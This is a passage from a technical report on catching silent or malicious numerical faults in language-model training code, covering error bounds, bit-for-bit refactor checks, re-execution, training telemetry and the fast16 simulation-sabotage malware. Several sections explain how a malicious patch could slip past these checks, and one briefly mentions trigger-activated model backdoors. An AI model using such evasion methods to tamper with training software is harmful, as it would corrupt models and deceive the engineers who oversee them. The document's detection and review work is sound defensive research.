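Multiplying this out, x₁ and x₂ each pick up two error factors and x₃ picks up one. In a sum of n numbers, x₁ picks up n − 1 factors. Their product can differ from 1 by at most

γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u),

provided (n − 1)u is less than 1. The total error is therefore at most γ × (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|).

This bound assumes that every rounding is as large as possible and goes in the same direction. *Deterministic and Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Mixed-Precision Arithmetic* (2024) calls such bounds very pessimistic, especially for many operations in low precision. According to Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, an old rule of thumb is that errors typically grow in proportion to √n × u, because many of them cancel. For positive numbers, the two estimates give these errors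 as a share of the total:

| Numbers added | fp32, worst case | fp32, rule of thumb | bf16, worst case | bf16, rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0006% | 0.00006% | 63% | 4% |
| 4,096 | 0.024% | 0.0004% | No bound | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.3% | 0.006% | No bound | Over 100% |

If a GPU kernel summed a million positive numbers in fp32 and wrongly multiplied the total by 0.95, the result would still be within the worst-case rounding-error bound. In bf16, the formula for that bound stops working at 257 numbers.

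The rule of thumb is much tighter, but it can be wrong when errors share a cause. In an example from *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a program rounds one number to bf16, multiplies 4,096 ones by it and adds up the results. The same rounding error enters the sum 4,096 times, and the total is off by 8. A calculation that treated the errors as independent would allow only 1.42.

The order of addition also affects the bound. If a program adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, each number goes through only about log₂(n) additions. *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) notes that the worst-case error then grows with log₂(n) instead of n. A million numbers need 20 rounds, so the fp32 bound falls from 6.3% to about 0.00012%. Adding 4,096 ones this way in bf16 gives exactly 4,096, because every partial total is a power of two.

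No summation order helps much when large numbers cancel. In the earlier fp32 example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gave 0 instead of 1. The absolute values of the three numbers add up to about 200 million, so the bound allows an error of about 24, well above the actual error of 1.

### Tools that calculate bounds

Several tools derive error bounds automatically. Daisy follows the range of possible values and errors through a program one operation at a time. FPTaylor and Satire use derivatives to work out how much each rounding can affect the output.

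Suppose a program computes (a + b) × c, with all three inputs between 1 and 2. The addition can introduce an error of up to u(a + b), which the multiplication scales to u(a + b)c. The multiplication adds its own rounding error of up to u(a + b)c. The total, 2u(a + b)c, is largest when every input is 2, which gives a bound of 16u, or about 0.00000095 in fp32.

This leaves out a tiny term in u². Tirpankar, Das and Gopalakrishnan (2025) explain in *Satire* that their tool ignores such terms, which lets it handle much larger programs. The shortcut is reasonable in fp32 and 64-bit fp64, where they tested it, but riskier in bf16, where u is much larger.

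FPTaylor's reported limit is about 200 operators. Das, Briggs and colleagues (2020) reported in *An Abstraction-guided Approach to Scalable and Rigorous Floating-Point Error Analysis* that the first version of Satire handled more than 200,000. The current version can analyse about 4 million in roughly an hour on an ordinary desktop computer, depending on the program. Analysing the multiplication of two 128 × 128 matrices took it 14 minutes, or 9 minutes with a setting that summarises parts of the program.

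Language models use far larger matrices. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, roughly 33,000 times as many. Users of Satire must also write out every loop in full and declare a range for each input.

Its bounds are often fairly close to real errors. For a 128 × 128 multiplication that mixed fp32 and fp64, the proved bound was 0.0020 and the largest error in a million random tests was 0.0008. For the 64 × 64 version, though, the bound was about 19 times the largest observed error. A reviewer could compare the bounds for a small example before and after a patch, and a drop in precision should stand out.

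### Bounds for GPU kernels

Shi's tool, numoracle, calculates a separate rounding-error limit for each output of a GPU kernel on a particular input. The tester supplies a simple reference and a precision plan, which lists where the code rounds and in which formats. The tool runs the reference in fp64 and estimates how far rounding could move each result. The plan doesn't specify the order of addition, so legitimate reordering doesn't cause a failure.

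Shi tested 13 operators from three libraries and recorded no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct code on each of two GPU models. The tool caught 116 of 124 inserted faults, which included extra rounding steps and running totals in too low a precision. Four sets of fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83. Three of the eight faults the tool missed put the small constant ε in the wrong place in a normalisation formula. This changed the result by about a millionth on ordinary inputs, but the error was much larger on inputs close to ε in size, and the tool caught it every time on those inputs.

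The precision plan could also help reviewers. If a patch changes a running total from fp32 to bf16, its author has to change the plan too or risk failing the test. Reviewers should therefore check changes to the plan as they would check changes to a tolerance, since a malicious author could loosen either one.

By default, numoracle assumes that rounding errors average out to zero. A stricter mode drops that assumption but allows larger errors. Code in the Liger-Kernel library once had a bug where it calculated part of a gradient after rounding too early. The default mode detected the bug on all 20 fp16 inputs where the model was very confident, while the strict mode detected it on none.

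Shi also found that correct code can have a consistent bias. One library's gradient for an operator that encodes word positions was off in the same direction in every run. Testing average signed errors would therefore require measuring the existing code's bias first.

*TAO* (Yao, Su et al., 2025) compared worst-case rounding-error limits with errors measured on four GPU models. For individual operators in language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The paper also simulated attacks that altered numbers inside a model while staying within the allowed error. Up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded against worst-case limits on one language model, and none succeeded against limits based on measurements. However, the measured limits are not guaranteed to hold for inputs or machines that were not tested.

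Bounds for whole networks are less developed. *TorchLean* (2026) describes machine-checked proofs that combine the bounds of individual operators across a network. These proofs rely on a model of arithmetic that has not been proved to match real hardware.

### Identical output as a review rule

Many patches shouldn't change any results, such as refactors that rename variables, move code between files or split long functions. A project can require every patch described as a pure refactor to leave outputs identical bit for bit.

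Bit-for-bit comparison needs no tolerance. If the patch also multiplies a gradient by 1.005, or even by 1.00001, some of the fp32 outputs will almost certainly change. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer either, since the old version supplies the expected output.

The tester should first run the old version twice on the same input. If the two outputs differ, a difference between the old and new versions is weak evidence that the code change caused it. Argonne's 50-step check is similar but compares only the loss, gradient size and memory use. Comparing every parameter after each step would be stricter, because two different gradients can have the same size.

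Comparing outputs still covers only the inputs someone tried. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Ziteng Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker that analyzes compiled code and works for all inputs. For each output, it reconstructs the order in which the code combines numbers. It treats a + b and b + a as the same, because swapping two numbers never changes their rounded sum, but it distinguishes (a + b) + c from a + (b + c).

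In tests on 51,152 compiled versions of 47 GPU kernels, whenever the checker certified two versions as equivalent, their outputs matched. However, it often fails to recognise that two versions match. For one attention kernel, it sorted 2,720 versions into 2,655 groups, while grouping them by output gave only 266. A project could automatically accept a refactor that the checker certifies, and otherwise run both versions and compare the outputs.

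### What changes the bits

Results can change between runs even when nobody has touched the code. The usual causes are these:

| Cause | What happens | What to do in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic additions | Threads add to a shared total in whatever order they arrive | Use code that adds in a fixed order |
| Batch size | A GPU kernel splits its sums differently when it processes more examples at once | Keep all sizes the same |
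| Autotuning | A compiler times several versions and keeps the fastest, which may add in a different order | Reuse the same choice |
| Library or GPU model | NVIDIA's matrix library, cuBLAS, chooses its method by rules that vary between releases and chips | Keep both the same |
| Driver update | The driver may translate the program into machine code differently | Keep the same driver |

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab argued that batch size is the main reason language models give different answers to the same prompt. Its post, which Willison (2025) quotes, notes that the forward pass often contains no atomic additions. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large language model, names atomic additions as a common cause of differences in the backward pass, which is used in training.

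PyTorch's deterministic mode replaces some operators with reproducible versions and reports an error where none exists. Yang and colleagues note that the reproducibility guarantee covers only one release on one platform. If a patch changes a fast GPU kernel that deterministic mode replaces, a review test run in that mode never runs the changed code.

### The speed cost of a fixed order

Thinking Machines Lab published GPU kernels that are batch-invariant, meaning they give the same result for an example regardless of what else is in the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a model using them gave identical output in 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5%. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

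*LLM-42* (2026) measured how much batch invariance slows matrix multiplication. NVIDIA's library reached 527 trillion operations per second, and the batch-invariant version reached 194. LLM-42 instead runs the fast code, checks the result with reproducible code, and rolls back if they disagree. *CoRun* (2026) avoids much of the slowdown by padding batches to a fixed size.

More recent results suggest that the slowdown can be much smaller. Yang and colleagues changed a compiler so that it always added numbers in the same balanced order. In 19 of 27 tests, the compiled code ran within 10% of the speed of code with no fixed order, though the slowest reached only 57% of that speed. DeepSeek-V4 uses deterministic, batch-invariant GPU kernels for both training and running the model, and its developers describe the overhead as minimal. They are reporting on their own system, so an outside measurement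 would be useful.

These drawbacks matter less for code review than for a months-long training run. A project could use slow reproducible code for a 50-step comparison, then switch back to fast code.

Strict comparison can also expose existing bugs. Yang and colleagues wrote their own GPU kernels to match cuBLAS bit for bit, and tested them on 110,813 combinations of matrix sizes. All but 60 matched, and those 60 mismatches came from a cuBLAS bug that left out the last few terms of some long sums. In one case, multiplying matrices filled with ones should have given 8,648 in every entry, but on some newer chips cuBLAS returned 8,640. This 0.09% error is just inside PyTorch's default fp16 tolerance of 0.1%. PyTorch's ordinary matrix multiplication doesn't use the faulty method, so the bug probably affected few PyTorch users.

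### Re-running training steps

Independent parties can also repeat part of a training run and compare the results. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for customers who pay other companies to train a model. At least two companies run the same job, and if their final models differ, a referee with little computing power works out which one is wrong.

During training, each company saves copies of the model at intervals and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, for each copy. The referee finds the first interval where the hashes differ. The companies re-run that interval, saving copies more often, until they narrow the difference to a single training step. They then compare hashes for each operator in that step, and the referee recalculates only the first operator on which they disagree. With 20 copies at each stage, the companies repeat less than 6%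 of the training.

A project could use the same search to compare two versions of a training framework. The DeepSpeed patch that lost most of the gradients should have caused a difference at the first update with several micro-batches. The search would have led a developer to the optimiser, whose inputs no longer matched, and the developer could then have looked for the missing copy.

Honest companies have to get identical bits on different GPUs, so Arun and colleagues wrote a library of reproducible operators called RepOps. Its matrix multiplication calculates many outputs at once but adds the terms of each output in order. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with RepOps took 67% longer than with ordinary PyTorch on an NVIDIA A100, and 374% longer on a smaller T4. RepOps supports only fp32 and a single GPU, so it doesn't cover the exchange of gradients between GPUs.

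There are alternatives to fixing the order. Arun and colleagues describe an earlier method by Srivastava and colleagues, which calculates in higher precision, rounds the result, and records some of the rounding decisions so that another machine can repeat them. For a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, this produced 18 megabytes of records per step. TAO accepts small differences instead of requiring identical bits. It increased a language model's response time by 0.3%.

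*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a method for fp32 code that splits each sum according to its length alone. Different GPU models should then produce the same bits if each follows the fp32 standard. This would make it easier to tell a faulty chip from faulty code.

### Two parties running the same altered code

Re-execution catches a company that departs from the agreed program, but not a fault in the program itself. If a patch halves every gradient and both companies install it, they will compute the same wrong parameters. Their hashes will match, so Verde will report no dispute.

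Verde guarantees the right result if at least one company is honest, but an honest company can install a malicious patch without knowing it. Arun and colleagues raise a related problem: the companies should be unlikely to suffer the same faults, as they might if they used the same data centre. Shared software is an equally serious risk. The referee checks the list of operations against the model the customer specified, but software may generate the backward part of that list automatically, and everyone who uses the same faulty derivative formula will then get the same wrong list.

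At least one party therefore needs different code. An older version of the same framework is convenient because its results should match bit for bit if nothing relevant has changed, but it will also contain any fault introduced before that version. A separately written framework is less likely to contain the same fault, but it will probably add numbers in a different order, so the parties would have to compare results within error bounds.

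### Patches that are meant to change the bits

Bit-for-bit comparison can't verify a patch that is expected to change the output. Bug fixes and new random-number generators change it directly. A faster GPU kernel often adds numbers in a different order, and switching from fp32 to bf16 changes the rounding. An attacker can avoid the refactor rule by describing a malicious patch as one of these changes.

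The rule is still useful because it makes it harder to pass off a malicious change as a refactor. Authors would have to say whether their patch should change any results, and a bot could reject a supposed refactor that does. PyTorch could also use the rule to enforce Edward Yang's request that authors keep cosmetic edits separate from changes in behaviour.

Some optimisations can also satisfy the rule. Yang and colleagues explain that loading data earlier, or dividing the outputs among threads differently, doesn't have to change the order of addition within each output. Their faster version of the cuBLAS replacement produced the same bytes as their original in all 154,904 comparisons. If an optimisation does change the order, the author could first show that the old and new code match when both use a fixed order, and then let the compiler choose a faster order.

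A precision change needs a different argument. An error bound can show how much accuracy the new format might lose, and numoracle can check that the code loses no more than its precision plan allows. Neither shows how much accuracy a model can lose before it trains badly.

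## Whether a training run reveals the damage

Engineers who train a large model record its loss, the size of its gradient and its scores on evaluation tests. This training telemetry would quickly expose a patch that stopped the model from learning. It is much less likely to expose a patch that makes the model learn slightly worse, because the team usually doesn't know how the same run would have gone with the original code.

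### What the curves measure

A language model's loss is normally the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. If p is 0.25, the loss is 1.39 nats. A falling loss means the model is getting better at predicting the tokens in its training objective. Wen and colleagues point out that a falling loss doesn't show whether those are the right tokens, whether the framework loaded the right weights, or whether each update followed the intended formula.

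Their validation system, Plumbline, found examples of all three. In one framework's training code for GLM-5.3-Flash, the loss left out the token that ends a reply, so the model didn't learn when to stop. The loss still fell as usual because it didn't count errors on that token.

In another case, a framework swapped the rows and columns of a weight matrix in all 32 of gpt-oss-20b's experts, the sub-networks that the model divides its tokens among. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing at random among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.2, so the model was worse than random. Yet the loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's convergence checks, which test for stable training and ignore the loss value itself. Anyone who knew the correct starting loss would have spotted the fault immediately, but nobody knows exactly what the loss of a model trained from scratch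 should be after 10,000 steps.

The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients. It shows sudden instability well, but it reduces billions of numbers to one. Wen and colleagues found that some small weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash's attention layers received eight times their proper gradient because the code added up contributions from eight GPUs twice. If these weights' gradients normally made up 0.1% of the sum of squares, the error would raise the gradient norm by only about 3%.

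Evaluation scores are closer to what users care about, but they are noisy. If a model gets half the questions right on a 1,000-question test, its score has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Training adds more variation. An earlier study that Wen and colleagues cite found that identical training runs with fixed random seeds differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 points.

The software under suspicion also computes the training loss. The loss-averaging error, for instance, affected both the reported loss and the gradients. A team can avoid this problem by saving the model at intervals and measuring its loss with a separate, simple program.

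Someone also has to notice a problem. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the loss of BloombergGPT, a language model for finance, stopped improving for seven days before its developers noticed. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) still describes the signals teams rely on as coarse, noisy and only periodically sampled.

### Comparing runs with different seeds

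The clearest way to measure the damage would be to train the same model again with the same data and settings but clean code. Few teams would pay for a months-long run twice. They can forecast the final loss from smaller runs, but if those runs used the altered code, the forecast will include the damage. An older model is a poor baseline because its data and design usually differ.

Even with clean runs available, the team has to allow for the random seed, which sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its data. Suppose, for illustration, that the final loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1%, though a team would have to measure its own figure. A fault that raised the loss by 1% would then stand out at ten standard deviations, but one that raised it by 0.1% would look like an ordinary change of seed.

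Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. If the seed's standard deviation is σ and the fault raises the loss by Δ, separating the two averages by three standard errors takes

n = 2 × (3σ/Δ)²

runs of each version. When Δ equals σ, that is 18 runs with the clean code and 18 with the altered code, which is feasible for a small model but not for a large one.

Using the same seed and data order for both versions works much better. In one of Plumbline's tests, repeated runs differed in loss by at most 0.02%, while a run restarted from a checkpoint without the optimiser's step count differed from an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%. With so little noise, even a fault that changed the loss by 0.1% would be visible. However, Plumbline's standard runs last only 100 steps on each dataset, and small differences can grow over a longer run. A short paired run therefore takes little compute and can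 reveal small faults, but it can't rule out a fault that builds up slowly or appears late in training.

### What a small loss increase costs

A tiny rise in loss can still waste a lot of computing. Researchers often describe a model's loss as a fixed floor, which no amount of training removes, plus a reducible part that falls as a power of the compute used:

reducible loss = k × C^(−α),

where C is the compute, and k and α are constants estimated from earlier runs. If a fault raises the reducible loss by a fraction d, the team needs (1 + d)^(1/α) times as much compute to get back to the loss it would have had. With α = 0.05 and a 1% increase, this is 1.01²⁰, or about 1.22, so the fault costs 22% more compute. On a run that cost $100 million, that would be $22 million.

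The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| α | Extra compute for a 0.1% increase | For a 1% increase | For a 3% increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3.4% | 39% | 168% |
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 22% | 81% |
| 0.10 | 1.0% | 10% | 34% |
| 0.15 | 0.7% | 7% | 22% |

For small increases, the extra compute is roughly d/α, so halving α doubles it. A team should use an exponent fitted to its own models and data.

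The increase is also harder to see on most charts, because these percentages apply to the reducible loss and charts usually show the total. If the total is 2 nats and the floor is 1.7, a 1% rise in the reducible part is 0.003 nats, or 0.15% of the total. That is only 1.5 times the seed variation assumed above. The floor and the exponent have to come from the same fit, because assuming a higher floor gives a steeper exponent for the same loss curve. Even at an exponent of 0.15, a fault that wastes 7% of the compute could be mistaken for seed variation.

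### Finding a fault in one step

Looking inside a single training step avoids waiting for the loss to change. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in code that splits a model's word embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, across several GPUs. Each GPU used a wrong mask to select the tokens that belonged to its part of the table. Training took 4,000 steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, before the loss differed by 3% from that of a correct version. The paper's tool, also called TTrace, found the bug from one step in 54 seconds.

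TTrace runs one step of the distributed program and one step of a single-GPU reference, starting from the same parameters and data. It compares the numbers that enter and leave each part of the model in the forward and backward passes. To decide how much difference to allow, it runs the reference again with inputs altered by about one rounding error and measures how much each result changes.

In bf16, correct versions differed by a small multiple of the format's rounding error, while the bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted caused errors around 100 times that rounding error. The embedding bug had its largest effect in the first few layers, and later layers removed much of it, which may help explain why the loss changed so slowly. To locate a bug, TTrace gives every part of the model fresh, matching inputs, so an error in one part can't spread to the next.

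TTrace detected all 11 known bugs it was tested on. It also found three new ones in current versions of Megatron-LM and NVIDIA's TransformerEngine library, all confirmed by NVIDIA. This is strong evidence that comparing intermediate results is better than watching the loss for detecting faults in how a framework splits the work.

The method depends on a correct reference. If a patch gives PyTorch a wrong derivative formula, and both the reference and the program being tested use it, their results will agree and the method will miss the error. A GPU kernel that multiplied every output by 1.005 might also pass, since the error is only about 1.3 times the largest relative rounding error in bf16. The reference also has to fit on one GPU, so the researchers tested smaller models. Faults that appear only in a full-sized model or after many steps would require another check.

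### The BLOOM-176B fault

In 2022, a project led by Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, an open language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues describe how the model's weights went wrong while the loss looked normal.

The cause was a bug in how DeepSpeed's bf16 optimiser handled gradient clipping, which scales down a gradient that exceeds a set size. The project split most layers across GPUs but kept a full copy of the small normalisation layers on each GPU, and these copies should have stayed identical. For these layers, DeepSpeed clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. Suppose a weight is 1, the learning rate is 0.01, and clipping should reduce the gradient from 2 to 0.5. With plain gradient descent, one step moves the first GPU's copy to 0.995 and the other copies to 0.98. These differences can accumulate over many steps.

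Each GPU kept using its own copy, so the model could keep learning and its loss looked normal. The harm would appear when somebody merged the copies into one model, for example to release it. The developers found the bug after 10 days, while investigating something else. According to the paper, merging the weights and limiting the damage took another 9 days, but in their conference slides Jiang, Zhou and colleagues give 4 days for diagnosis and repair.

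They also reproduced the bug in a small model. Merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000 steps. The BLOOM developers might have noticed the problem sooner if they had regularly merged a saved copy of the model and measured its loss separately. Checking that the copies were equal would have found it almost immediately.

### Rules that a healthy run should obey

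Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to find such rules automatically. It records function calls and changes to the model during short runs of trusted example programs, then looks for patterns of five kinds:

- two values stay equal;
- one event always happens during another, such as a parameter change during an optimiser update;
- certain functions run in a fixed order;
- a function's arguments stay the same, or always differ, across calls;
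- a function's output has certain properties, such as the right number format.

Most patterns hold only in some circumstances. In the BLOOM example, parameters on different GPUs usually differ because each GPU holds a different part of a layer. There were 38 mismatched pairs for every matching pair. TrainCheck compares the cases where a pattern holds with those where it fails and looks for a condition that separates them. In this example, it found that parameters the framework has marked as not split should match across the GPUs that share a layer. If TrainCheck can't find such a condition, it discards the pattern.

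The tool learned this rule from a run on two GPUs with a different optimiser. In a small reproduction of the BLOOM bug, it raised an alarm at the third step, right after the first faulty clipping. It stores a hash of each tensor, so even a tiny difference between the copies triggers an alarm.

TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors, each within one step of the fault. Automatic detectors that watched the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found only two, both cases in which the model had stopped learning altogether. One of these detectors also kept raising alarms on healthy runs, partly because the loss normally falls quickly at the start. TrainCheck also helped find six previously unknown bugs.

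The 18 out of 20 result is not an estimate of how many malicious patches TrainCheck would catch. Its designers chose the five kinds of rule after studying real silent errors, and 6 of the 20 test cases came from that study. Some of the 20 were simple mistakes that break an obvious rule, such as forgetting to reset the gradients between steps. Still, checking during training clearly finds bugs that earlier checks can't. Gwardys judged that a check before training could detect only three of 18 errors across two collections, one of which was TrainCheck's public collection.

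False alarms seem manageable. On programs without known bugs, the false positive rate stayed below 2% when TrainCheck had learned from five or six examples. But for one real bug, 48 of the 100 violations it reported were irrelevant, although the researchers say these were easy to dismiss. With 100 rules active, TrainCheck usually slowed realistic training by less than 2%.

A malicious numerical patch could easily obey all these rules. If a faulty formula halved the gradient on every GPU, the copies would stay equal, the optimiser would still change the parameters, and the functions would run in the normal order. TrainCheck's hashes show whether two tensors are equal, but not whether either is correct. TrainCheck also can't examine code produced by torch.compile or the inside of GPU kernels such as FlashAttention. And if the example programs ran on an altered framework, it could learn rules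 that fit the altered behaviour. Where possible, those programs should run on an older version or a separate framework.

### Plumbline's independent references

In Plumbline, Wen and colleagues try to avoid this dependence on the code under test by comparing each part of a run with something the code didn't produce. The reference may be a file from the model's official release, a result worked out by hand, a separate implementation, a more precise recalculation or a saved copy of the training state. To test whether the framework loads a model properly, for example, they first fill every parameter with NaN, so any parameter the loader skips is obvious.

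In September and October 2026, they applied Plumbline to five models and three frameworks, in 13 combinations. It found 61 problems, 32 of them silent:

| How Plumbline first found the problem | Problems | Silent problems |
|---|---|---|
| Checks of data, saved models, optimiser updates and similar steps | 26 | 23 |
| Comparing one training step with a reference | 10 | 6 |
| Reading the code while preparing the checks | 4 | 2 |
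| Watching whole runs for stable training | 21 | 1 |

At least 16 of the silent problems occurred in runs that passed the convergence checks. One framework stored weights in bf16 and updated them directly, so most updates were too small to change the stored values. In a sample of weights that should have changed in one step, 92% kept their old values, while the loss looked normal.

These results show that a healthy-looking run proves little, but they don't measure what share of all silent faults Plumbline catches. Plumbline tested newly released models, which use code that few people have run before. Of the 61 causes, 27 were in packages the frameworks depend on, so a team that reviewed only the framework's own patches would have missed them.

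For gradients, exact agreement is too much to expect, so Plumbline measures the noise first. It takes the first layers of the real model, trains one step, and compares the gradient g of each group of parameters with a gradient g_ref that separate code calculates in fp32 on a CPU:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. It also measures two noise floors. One is the difference between two runs of the same training code, and the other is the difference between bf16 and fp32 runs of the reference. The group fails if s is more than four times the larger floor. Plumbline applies the same kind of limit to the loss of the worst document in the batch, which is more sensitive to a local fault than an average would be.

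In Wen and colleagues' tests, runs without a known defect were at most 3.44 times the noise floor, and runs that failed because of a known defect were at least 4.35 times. A limit of four separates the two groups, but the second group by definition contains only defects that exceeded the limit, so these figures don't measure how many smaller defects passed.

If the noise floor is 1%, the limit is 4%. A fault that made every gradient in the group 3% too large would then give an s of about 3.2% and pass. Estimating the overall factor directly, as described earlier for operator tests, would probably expose this fault. A constant 3% error is usually harmless, but an error of the same size that always pushed the parameters in a wrong direction could matter much more, as the rounding faults in FlashAttention did.

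When some of Plumbline's other limits could hide a particular fault, the check inserts that fault into a copy of its input and passes only if it detects the fault. A project could do the same with gradients that are slightly too large. Plumbline would still miss a fault in code that the framework and the reference share.

### Small errors from faulty chips

Faulty chips also show how small errors affect training, because researchers can run the same code on a healthy chip as a clean baseline. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) reports that during pretraining, the loss on faulty machines was almost identical to the loss on a healthy one, but the weights gradually diverged. On one faulty machine, the weights matched the healthy machine's exactly for 450 steps and then began to diverge quickly.

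The weights drifted at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, even though some machines made far more errors than others. The paper suggests that the drift depends more on the training process, which amplifies small differences, than on the errors. In another test, models trained on faulty machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model no more than a model trained with a different data order did. So a change in the weights is strong evidence that something differed between two runs, but it doesn't show that the model got worse.

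*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent errors in Llama models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some errors acted like harmless noise, but others caused NaNs, brief jumps in the loss or gradient norm, or lasting changes to the parameters. Detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest step reduced the harm, because an intermittent fault will probably not recur. Repeating the step would normally not help against a malicious patch, which would produce the same wrong update again.

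Whether a failure recurs at the same step can help engineers tell a faulty GPU from a bug in the code. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs at ByteDance that started from the same saved model. The loss jumped in some runs, at a different step each time, while others ran normally. Engineers concluded that a GPU was faulty, since a bug in the code would usually make the runs fail at the same point.

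Hardware errors are common enough in large runs to confuse an investigation. Zheng and colleagues cite figures from Meta that imply about one silent GPU error every eight days on 16,000 GPUs. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective GPUs, and engineers sometimes spent weeks looking for software bugs that didn't exist. A team could make the opposite mistake and blame a software fault on the hardware.

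ByteDance's diagnosis system gives two groups of GPUs the same data and compares hashes of their results. The results should match bit for bit, so a mismatch points to a faulty chip. The check slows training by 3%, but the fixed order of arithmetic it needs had no measurable effect on speed. Although the check duplicates part of the training run, it can't reveal a faulty patch because both groups run the same software.

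### Damage confined to rare inputs

So far, the damage has mostly been general, such as a slightly higher loss or a lower benchmark score. A fault could also affect only certain inputs, and average loss is a very weak test for that. Suppose a fault affects one token in 100,000 and raises that token's loss from 2 to 10 nats. The average rises by 0.00008 nats, or 0.004% if the average loss is 2. Even the repeated runs in Plumbline's test differed by up to five times that much.

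The test data may also contain no affected inputs. If one document in a million triggers the fault, a test set of 10,000 random documents has about a 1% chance of including one. Rerunning the test wouldn't help, because it would use the same documents.

Accidental bugs can have narrow effects too. Wen and colleagues found problems that affected only long sequences, very short documents or documents packed together in a particular way. The missing end-of-reply token in GLM-5.3-Flash is another example, since the model could predict the words of a reply well and still fail to stop at the end. A user would notice this quickly, but the average loss did not show it.

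Teams can make such damage easier to detect by reporting the loss separately for different document lengths, languages, subjects and kinds of token, and by looking at the worst documents as well as the average. In the example above, the affected tokens have five times their normal loss, so a separate curve for them would expose the fault immediately. However, the loss is noisier for small groups. With 1,000 groups and an alarm threshold of three standard deviations above normal, chance alone would cause one or two false alarms at each evaluation.

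This only works for groups the team thinks to create. Researchers have demonstrated backdoors that activate only on a trigger the attacker chose, and an ordinary test set is unlikely to contain that trigger. A malicious numerical patch would have to produce such a specific effect through the training arithmetic, which is much harder than making a model generally worse. If it succeeded, the usual training curves would probably look normal.

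## Known attacks on numerical computation

The fast16 malware, whose main parts date from 2005, altered engineering and physics simulations on infected computers to make them give wrong answers. Academic researchers have since shown that altered training code, compilers and random-number generators can plant hidden behaviour in machine-learning models or falsify safety checks on them. Most of these attacks needed much more than a small change to the arithmetic.

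### How fast16 altered simulations

SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, released the first public analysis, *fast16*, in April 2026. It describes malware that spreads between Windows computers and can install a driver, which runs inside the operating system. When Windows reads a program from disk, the driver compares the program's code with 101 rules and changes any matching code in memory. Most of the rules redirect the program in ways common in malware, but one inserts a block of floating-point arithmetic that changes the program's results.

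To find out which programs the attackers were targeting, SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The strongest candidates were LS-DYNA (crash and explosion simulation), PKPM (structural analysis) and MOHID (water modelling).

According to Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), the inserted arithmetic takes effect only once a quantity in the simulation has grown to five times an earlier value. It then leaves low values unchanged, reduces higher ones linearly, and returns a fixed number for values above an upper limit. Reversemode thought LS-DYNA was a likely target but had no solid evidence, and guessed that the simulations concerned the strength of materials.

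A later analysis, Symantec's *Fast16*, confirms that LS-DYNA and a similar program, AUTODYN, were targets. Symantec argues that the attackers wanted to disrupt simulations of nuclear weapons, in which explosives compress uranium. Two of the malware's three methods act only if the simulation uses certain models of explosives and the density of the material reaches 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium's normal density is about 19, and according to Symantec it can reach 30 only under the shock of an implosion. The settings that Reversemode examined include a reference value of 19.0, which fits this explanation, although Reversemode could not tell what the value stood for.

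In one method, the reported pressure falls from its true value at a density of 30 to 1% of that value at 60. At a density d between those limits, the program reports this share of the true pressure:

1 − 0.99 × (d − 30)/30.

That is about 90% at a density of 33 and about 50% at 45. SentinelLABS had described the errors as small but systematic, but according to Symantec, they start small and can become very large. The attack was hard to notice mainly because it was selective. An engineer who tested an infected copy of LS-DYNA by simulating a car crash would have got the right answer.

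### The same wrong answer on every machine

Repeating a calculation on a clean computer would have exposed fast16's tampering. SentinelLABS infers that fast16 copied itself to other machines on the same network so that a repeated calculation would probably be wrong in the same way. Symantec adds that fast16 was built to stay inside the target's network.

To detect the false results, engineers at the target site would have needed a machine that had never been on their network, or a different simulation program that fast16 didn't alter. Symantec points out that an expert might also have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed individual outputs but not related quantities. Re-running a training step to check it can miss tampering when both parties have installed the same altered framework.

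### Who built fast16, and whether it worked

The 2005 date comes from timestamps in the files. Programmers can forge these, but the date fits the rest of the malware, which was designed for Windows 2000 and XP and checks for security products of that era.

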